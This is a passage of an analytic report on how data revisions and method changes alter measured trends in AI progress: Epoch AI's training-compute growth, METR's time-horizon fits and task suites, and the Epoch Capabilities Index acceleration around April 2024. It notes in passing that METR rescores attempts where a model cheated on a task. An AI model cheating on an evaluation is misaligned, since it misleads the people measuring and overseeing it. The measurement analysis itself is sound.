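A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those 73 values gives a doubling time of about 10 months, instead of 3.7 months. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly six months to three and a half years. Restoring the 2022 values and dates of the two AlphaGo programs shortens the doubling time only to nine months, so late entries probably account for most of the change.

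Of the 35 models from 2016 and 2017 in the current table, 13 used less compute than AlexNet did in 2012. These 13, most of them small language models, lower the end of the trend line. Sevilla and colleagues had expected a larger sample to shorten the doubling time in recent years, but here it has lengthened it.

The estimated growth rate since 2010, however, has hardly changed. It was 4.4 times a year in the 2022 paper, 4.1 in 2024 and 4.4 again in December 2026. Changes in the mix of models have little effect on this rate because compute grows by a factor of billions over 16 years, but they can noticeably affect a rate measured over five years.

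### The break near 2010

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The earlier estimate is based on only 19 models and has an uncertainty interval of 17 to 29 months. But the two rates are so far apart that ordinary data revisions could hardly remove the acceleration.

The date when training compute began to grow faster is much less certain than the change itself. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" chooses 2010 over 2012, the year of AlexNet, based on the history of the field rather than an estimate from the compute data. By 2010, researchers were already training large models on graphics chips, and deep networks were competing well on some standard tasks. Starting the new era in 2012 instead changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. OpenAI's addendum to "AI and Compute",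 which covers systems back to 1959, starts the faster era in 2012, but its estimates for the older systems are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

### A jump in 2015 and a slowdown in 2018

Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large models emerge in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. The training compute of these models began at about 100 times the main trend and then grew more slowly, doubling every 10 months. The authors picked out the group by eye and then chose a threshold to match their selection, 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from around the same time. Lower thresholds gave similar growth rates, but the authors said they were not confident in the distinction.

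By May 2024 Epoch AI had replaced this threshold with the simpler top-10 rule. On the 2024 data, the old rule gave growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, and the new rule gave 5.3 times. Both calculations used the same dataset and estimates, so the gap came entirely from which models each rule counted. Anyone who compared an old published figure for large models with a new one could have mistaken the change of rule for an acceleration.

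Under the top-10 rule, the main change of the decade was a slowdown in training-compute growth around 2018. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred version because they distorted the trend. In that version, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after the slowdown, which could have begun anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. With the two programs included, the factor was only 3.3.

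Leaving out the two programs may matter less today, because their revised values are no longer far above those of their contemporaries. A new analysis that includes them should give results closer to those of the 2024 version that left them out.

The revision has a larger effect on a frontier series that keeps only record-setting models. With the 2022 values, no model exceeded AlphaGo Zero's training compute for almost four years. With the current values, new records include ResNeXt-101 in May 2018, Megatron-BERT in September 2019, AlphaStar a month later and GPT-3 in May 2020. The flat stretch now starts with GNMT in September 2016, and the record only triples over the next three years. An analyst who dated the slowdown from the last record before the flat stretch would place it 13 months earlier with the current values than with the 2022 values.

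In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth in training compute had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017. The stall no longer appears in the current table, where GPT-3 used about 370 times as much compute as the largest 2017 model. The difference comes from a change of definition that excludes AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. If those games are counted, Lyzhov's comparison is still roughly right.

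For notable models as a whole, the 2024 data showed no firm sign of a break in the trend. The best-fitting date for a change of slope was December 2018, but the 90 per cent interval ran from November 2013 to October 2023. A plain exponential trend described the data about as well as one with a break.

### The current rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The 2024 estimate for the top 10 language models since mid-2020 was also 5.0 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The new estimate covers two more years of models and uses the top 5 instead of the top 10, but the estimated rate is unchanged.

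The most recent data in the series are the least reliable, because developers may have trained larger models than any in the series without disclosing enough to estimate their training compute. If Epoch staff add those estimates later, measured growth for 2025 and 2026 will rise long after the models came out.

### Predicting GPT-4 from the trends of the time

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI tested whether past trends would have predicted the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It cut its database off at June 2020, just after GPT-3, and found that compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that includes the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

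This was a pseudo-real-time evaluation, because the 2024 database included older models and estimates that nobody had compiled in 2020. A forecaster in 2020 would have had OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and predicted about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 14 times the actual figure. A year later, a forecaster using Lyzhov's doubling time of over two years would have predicted less than 8 × 10²³ FLOP, at most 1/25 of the actual figure.

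The published trends did worse partly because they came from few models and followed different selection rules, not only because of revisions. The comparison is also uncertain because GPT-4's compute is a speculative estimate that could be off by a factor of 31, more than the error in OpenAI's prediction.

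## METR's time horizons, a corrected fit and a changed set of tasks

Training compute measures what developers put into a model rather than what the model can do. The best-known measure of AI ability over time is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California. It rates AI models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

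*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since corrected how it fits the horizons and has twice changed its set of tasks. Either kind of change can alter the trend among models METR measured long before.

### How METR calculates a horizon

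For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no reliable human times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. These estimates supply the times for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

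p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make each model's successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

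The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6 when the curve is written with natural logarithms.

A horizon is a point on a fitted curve, not the longest task a model has finished. A change to the curve can move the horizon even if every recorded success and failure stays the same.

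### The penalty METR removed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not look for the most likely curve. As METR explained in a note later that month, it maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The second term penalises steep curves, so every model's curve was slightly too shallow. METR called this a mistake and raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A shallower curve can raise a strong model's time horizon and lower a weak model's. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks. The curve has to pass near that one point, so its slope, β, determines where it crosses 50 per cent. The horizon is 4 hours with β = 1 and 4 hours 40 minutes with β = 0.9. Now suppose a weak model succeeds at 20 per cent of 16-minute tasks. Its curve crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length, and a shallower slope makes that length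 shorter still, so its horizon is 4 minutes with β = 1 but less than 3½ minutes with β = 0.9.

The real penalty had the same effect, tending to lower the 50 per cent horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, with little change in between. Removing it cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, so a corrected horizon of 12 hours could have been as high as 15 hours before March. The 80 per cent horizons had generally been too low, and the fix changed them more for older models than for recent ones.

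### How the error steepened the trend

Newer models are mostly stronger, so an error that grows with a model's strength also grows with its release date. This changes the slope of the trend line, even though METR did not retest any model.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in 24 months. A correction that lowers only the last point by 20 per cent removes log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 of a doubling. That leaves 5.68 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the correction also raises the first point by 10 per cent, the doubling time becomes 4.3 months. Lowering every point by 20 per cent would not change the doubling time.

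This calculation uses only the two end points. A least-squares line through seven readings, one every four months, gives a doubling time of 4.1 months after the 20 per cent cut to the last reading, because the other six readings are unchanged. Forecasts change more than the doubling time does. Before the correction, extending the end-point trend by a year gives eight times the last reading. After it, the forecast starts 20 per cent lower and grows more slowly, so after a year it is 28 per cent lower.

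The size of the error at the newest point matters most for detecting sudden acceleration. When the trend doubles every four months, 0.32 of a doubling is nearly six weeks of progress. A detector running in February 2026 could have flagged that excess as the start of a faster trend.

### The same models on two sets of tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current values, offers two series. Version 1.0 uses the tasks from the original paper. Version 1.1, introduced in January 2026, follows the same method with a larger set. METR has published 50 per cent horizons under both versions for fifteen models released from March 2023 onwards, including these nine:

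| Model | Release | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 7 | 3 | −57% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 | 6 | −33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | Jun 2024 | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41 | 38 | −7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
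| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Rounding to whole minutes makes the percentages for the weakest models rough, but all nine models from before 2025 have a shorter horizon under version 1.1, and all six from 2025 have a longer one. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the fifteen horizons gives a doubling time of 5.0 months under version 1.0 and 4.0 months under version 1.1. The models and release dates are identical, so the shorter doubling time comes entirely from the change in how METR measured the horizons.

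The March correction cannot explain the pattern in the table. METR apparently did not refit the version 1.0 series, which still gives Opus 4.5 the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR announced in December 2025. Some of the version 1.1 figures in circulation may also predate the correction, in which case the penalty affects both columns and the differences come from the change of suite. If the version 1.1 figures do include the correction, it has already lowered those of the strong models and tended to raise those of the weak ones, so the new suite must have pushed them even further apart than the table shows.

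A new suite can also come with new attempts at old tasks or a change in the software that lets a model use tools. To isolate the effect of the new tasks, an analyst would fit both sets of results with the corrected formula, then repeat the version 1.1 fit using only the tasks in both suites.

The new suite also makes an acceleration appear larger. In both versions, a two-segment trend through the fifteen models fits best with a break in about March 2024. Under version 1.0, the doubling time falls from about 23 months before the break to 4.0 months after it. Under version 1.1, the horizon barely grows before the break and then doubles every 3.1 months, which makes the change in slope larger by half. The early slope is weak evidence, though, because it depends on only three models, two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Older models have values only under version 1.0, where the horizon rose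 from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022.

Another reason to be careful with this break comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who used the models' results to estimate how hard each task is for AI models, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

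The best models crossed that flat range in 2024. Under version 1.1, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 4 minutes in March, and o1 had a horizon of 38 minutes in December. Some of the acceleration after March 2024 may therefore come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially, but anyone dating a break in that growth should check whether it also appears in estimated difficulty.

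Some conclusions hold under both sets of tasks. In a forum comment on GPT-5's first published results, tdko argued that its 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. That curve reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. Version 1.1 raises GPT-5's figure to 32 minutes, and the highest figure for any model released in 2025, GPT-5.2's, is 55 minutes, still far short of 4 hours.

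### Choices that could move the figures again

In its March note, METR also tested other changes to the analysis, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours, so its estimate depended more on assumptions about the curve. As with the output gap, the newest values are the least certain, but here the reason is a lack of long tasks rather than a lack of later observations.

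| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows a weakness in the logistic curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, although real models occasionally fail them. A steep curve fits these failures badly, so even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower and the 50 per cent horizon longer, as the penalty did. Counting Opus 4.6's failures on these tasks as successes therefore lowers its 50 per cent horizon by three hours and nearly doubles its 80 per cent horizon, to over two hours.

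Giving all models the same slope largely avoids this problem. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian later found that the shared slope beat METR's standard method on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. It is a strong candidate if METR revises its formula again, and would lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by about 30 per cent.

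Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 per cent, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a cut of 60 per cent. A simpler check, capping all task times at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

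The private-task result depends on a handful of tasks. About 15 per cent of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100 per cent. Developers could have trained a model on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR treats the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. If so, adding a few long tasks of a different kind could move the figure just as far.

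All these results fall within the uncertainty METR had already reported. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) said in a January note that the error was about a factor of two in each direction before the suite began to run out of hard tasks. Errors are correlated across models, so comparisons between models are slightly more reliable than the individual estimates, but METR still saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the last.

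The doubling time is more stable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human times and included the failed attempts that METR leaves out. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, whereas most of METR's adjustments lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

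These findings are compatible with METR's. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope, and a large cut to only the newest point has a limited effect on it. In the seven-reading example, lowering the last reading by 36 per cent lengthens the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.3 months.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary engineer would need. That would understate strong models' horizons relative to weak models', and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

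### What METR's records preserve

METR keeps better public records of its revisions than many groups do. Its page has a dated update log, and METR left the version 1.0 series online when it introduced version 1.1. It also publishes its raw data and analysis code, so an analyst can set C back to 10 and apply the old formula to the current data.

The log is especially useful for spotting models that were added well after their release. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, but METR added them on 3 and 4 February 2026, so a real-time test for December 2025 should leave out both. The log also gives the date of the March correction and records a warning, on 8 May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

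The log does not give values before and after each change, and it has no entry for the introduction of version 1.1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears twice, in November 2025 and February 2026, presumably once for each version. Entries dated before 6 February 2026 predate the page, so METR must have compiled them afterwards or copied them from elsewhere. By 2 September the newest entry was still the one from May, although METR had published a horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate report in June.

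The old series does not exactly match the figures first published either. METR first gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 2 hours 42 minutes, but the version 1.0 series has 2 hours 53 minutes. For o3, tdko quoted 1 hour 32 minutes in 2025, and the series now has 1 hour 34 minutes. The abstract of the original paper, which METR must have updated because o3 came out after the first version, gives about 110 minutes for o3, and version 1.1 gives 2 hours 1 minute for it. Both "about an hour and a half" and "about two hours" can therefore be correct for o3, depending on the vintage.

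A full reconstruction would need copies of the task lengths and the results of every attempt as they stood at each update. METR's reviewers can rescore an attempt if the model cheated, and METR may also correct a task's length. The current files combine the effects of these changes. Outsiders cannot recreate the missing results by rerunning old models, because most of the tasks are private.

Revisions also spread to other databases. The values in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR, so a change to METR's formula can alter them without any decision by Epoch AI's staff. An acceleration that appears in both sources is therefore a single piece of evidence.

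### A third set of tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

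Both news reports say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper gave seven months for the period since 2019. Neither figure can be compared with 3.6 months to measure a change of pace, because the tasks differ and, for the seven-month figure, so do the periods. The comparison would show a slight acceleration from four months and a near doubling of the pace from seven. Version 1.1 shortened the doubling time of the same fifteen models by a full month, more than the difference between 4.0 and 3.6. To separate faster progress from the effect of the new tasks, an analyst would need results for a range of older models on those tasks.

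The change of tasks also makes some forecasts hard to score. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between roughly 15 and 40. By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, already considered the forecast much too conservative. The switch to version 1.1 explains little of the increase, since it raised Opus 4.5's horizon by only 11 per cent. But version 1.1 cannot reliably measure a horizon of 24 hours, and the November figures come from tasks that METR added after Cotra made the forecast. A horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, would be at the top of Cotra's range if hours on the old and new scales are equivalent.

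## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its 2024 acceleration

METR's time horizon comes from one suite of tasks, mostly in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outside researchers run on new models. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 of them. A single benchmark is informative for a few years at most, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones soon score near 100 per cent. The index covers a longer period by putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale.

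### How benchmark scores become one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index. It predicts each score as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model scores 73 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units above.

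METR fits a similar curve, but it measures the length of each task beforehand by timing people. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difficulties aren't known in advance, so a least-squares fit has to estimate every C, D and α at once. In the paper, the fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Because of this joint fit, one new result can shift every score. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a hard benchmark have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 50 per cent on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. Model B, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73 per cent, so its capability is 3.

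Testers then add a third model, which scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 62 per cent on the hard one. Its results alone would put the hard benchmark's difficulty at 1.5. The value that best fits both its results and model A's is about 1.75, so model B's estimated capability falls to about 2.75, although nobody has retested it.

Epoch AI tells users to expect such shifts and requires at least four benchmark results per model to keep scores stable. Ho and colleagues point out that scores can change even without new results. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They also think the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Later results can correct those estimates, which would also change the scores of all the models tested on those benchmarks.

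### Why two models have fixed scores

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so the data cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Researchers must choose both the zero point and the unit before they can compare one fit with another. Ho and colleagues did this by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

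The public index fixes two models instead: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150. Every other model's score is then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the paper, the two models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit of capability equals about 23.8 index points. The original GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, would score 125 on the index.

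Choosing other anchor values, such as 100 and 200, would stretch the whole scale evenly, so it would not move a break date or change the ratio between two slopes. Uneven changes to the scale can move the date and change the ratio. The two anchor models both came out after April 2024, nearly 14 months apart, and the index always rises by 20 points between them. If new results widen the gap in capability between the anchors but leave the gaps among older models alone, the older models move closer to 130. This makes measured progress before 2024 look slower and the acceleration look larger.

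### A break in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the index's pace of growth had changed. The standard index starts in 2023, so Epoch refitted it with extra models going back to December 2021, for a total of 149. It accepted some older models with only three benchmark results, though all those estimated to be at the frontier had at least four. The frontier series had 17 points, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

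A two-segment trend, tested with 5,000 candidate break dates, fitted best with a break on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

To check whether the break was worth including, they compared the two-segment trend with a single straight line on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better, and the two-segment trend scored lower on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). In 2,000 random resamples of the frontier points, it had the lower AIC about 90 per cent of the time and the lower BIC about 80 per cent of the time.

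The date of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI calculated these intervals by repeatedly drawing models at random from the full dataset and rebuilding the frontier from each draw. A typical draw omits more than a third of the models, so the intervals partly reflect the risk that the database lacks some entries. They do not account for errors in scores or release dates, because those values stay the same in every draw.

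Epoch AI originally fitted the later segment and then shifted it up or down to meet the earlier one. It later corrected this by fitting both segments together, after someone suggested that doing so would give a closer fit. The correction changed the slopes by only about 0.1 points a year and moved the best break from 9 April to 8 April.

Ho and colleagues found nearly the same acceleration. They estimated that frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold increase. At 23.8 index points per unit, those slopes are 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. The paper's text dates the break to April 2024, but the chart caption gives March. The increase fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for signalling an acceleration. The paper and the December analysis use the same statistical model and benchmark database, so their agreement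 is not independent confirmation.

### The scores nine months later

In a later analysis, Epoch AI published the index as it stood on 1 September 2026. The table compares some scores from that version with those from December 2025.

| Model | Release | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.6 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.3 | 127.6 |
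| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 128.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May version) | May 2024 | 132.3 | 127.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September version) | Sep 2024 | – | 132.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | – | 155.1 |

The September scores come from the standard index, while the December scores come from the special refit with extra old models. Adding those models could have shifted other scores slightly, so not every difference between the two sets is necessarily a revision over time.

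The change to Gemini 1.5 Pro has a clearer cause. In December the table had one entry for the model, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. By September there were two, a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The old score is close to that of the September version, so the December table probably listed the later version's results under the May date.

The split lowers the frontier in late May 2024 from 132.3 to GPT-4o's 128.8. It also makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score is fixed at 130, a frontier model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not count as one in December because the old entry made it appear that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached a higher score a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release.

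GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025 but was missing from the December table. It was added later, which raises the frontier at the end of 2025 from 154.0 to 155.1. Even without GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro would have lost the record, because the ordinary GPT-5.2 moved from two points below it to slightly above it.

Scores far below the anchors changed the most. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, rose from 91.4 to 96.0, and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B rose from 51.7 to 62.9. Neither model was ever near the frontier, so these changes do not affect it.

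More recent scores also changed. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, their scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Each increase equals roughly a month of progress at the recent pace.

### Whether the changes move the break

Epoch AI had checked how adding the old models in its December refit affected the rankings. The order hardly changed, and the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place. Epoch's staff took this as a sign that the general trends had not changed either.

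But rankings ignore the distances between scores, and a slope depends on those distances. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination (signs that models may have seen the questions in training) left the model rankings almost unchanged, with an agreement of 0.998, but moved the trend of the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a large change for an index that was falling by 0.73.

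Refitting the trend to the revised scores is a better check. On the December table, the method described above reproduces the published slopes and places the best break at the release of GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April, within a day of the published date. The next table shows how the result changes with the data. Its last two rows keep the December scores for the four oldest frontier models because the September table has no models from before 2023.

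| Frontier series | Points | Best break in 2024 | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 table | 17 | 9 April | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| With Gemini 1.5 Pro split | 17 | 13 May | 8.2 | 16.3 | 1.98 |
| With GPT-5.2 Pro added | 18 | 9 April | 8.3 | 15.4 | 1.85 |
| With both changes | 18 | 12 May | 8.2 | 16.1 | 1.96 |
| September 2026 scores, to December 2025 | 18 | 2 May | 8.3 | 15.7 | 1.88 |
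| September 2026 scores, to June 2026 | 22 | 30 April | 8.3 | 15.6 | 1.87 |

Splitting Gemini 1.5 Pro moves the best-fitting break about five weeks later and makes the acceleration larger, just as lowering the fourth reading did in the invented index at the start. But the two dates fit the split data almost equally well, with a break on 9 April giving a squared error only 0.5 per cent larger than one on 13 May.

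GPT-5.2 Pro has almost no effect on the date of the break, because its score lies very close to the existing trend line. The other revised scores move the break about ten days earlier, and six more months of data move it by only two or three days.

The revisions shift the estimated date of the break by weeks, while its 90 per cent interval covers 17 months. The data are therefore too imprecise to justify looking for a cause in the second week of April 2024. But after all of these revisions, there is still evidence that frontier progress sped up around 2024.

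### The four models behind the earlier slope

The slope before the break depends heavily on Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5, four models from December 2021 to March 2022. After them, the frontier hardly moved for a long time, rising by only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

The scores of these early models are very uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG scores 110.0, with an interval from 93.9 to 127.2, which extends above GPT-4's score. Models with similar scores gained up to about two points between the December and September tables. If these four had done the same, the slope before the break would be about 7.9 points a year and the best break would fall in late April.

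If the December series starts with GPT-4 instead, the trend before the break is nearly flat. A break at any point between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 then fits equally well, because only one frontier model comes before it. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 models. That is reasonable for the conclusion that progress accelerated, but estimating a ratio as precise as 1.85 requires the older models.

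### One break or two separate lines

A two-segment trend is only one way to describe an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The report applied them to four measures of AI progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, version 1.1
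- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools

The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a given date and measured how well it predicted later results. They then added one more observation and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months.

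On the first three measures, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

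The three measures on which progress sped up overlap in what they test. The capabilities index and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

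This test was a pseudo-real-time evaluation, because every window came from 2026 data. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight by giving reasoning models their own line. For the capabilities index, the test began with data up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out, when nobody forecasting had a reason to separate them.

### Why 14 and 6 cannot replace 15.5 and 8.3

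Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis uses the two-line approach. Its main finding is that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. These rates are lower than the earlier figures of 15.5 and 8.3 because they measure something different, not because of data revisions. The refits above use the September scores and give almost the same slopes as before.

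The December analysis estimated when the best model of any kind began to improve faster, while the September analysis estimated how fast the best model of each kind improved. Its non-reasoning series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it overlaps with the reasoning series for more than five months. Five of its ten models came out after o1-mini, the first model in the reasoning series, and none of those five was the best model overall. The non-reasoning series also leaves out the models from 2021 and 2022 that had made the earlier slope steeper.

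The reasoning and non-reasoning lines also do not have to meet. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, which makes part of the improvement appear as a one-off jump of 4.7 points. A two-segment trend cannot jump, so its steeper segment has to start earlier to reach the same level.

This may explain why the December result dated the acceleration earlier than the reasoning models Epoch AI linked it to. The best estimate of the break was five months before the first such model, and the 90 per cent interval ended about three weeks before it. The September lines would cross in early February 2024 if they were extended backwards. A real jump in September could therefore produce an estimated break in the spring, even if nothing special happened then.

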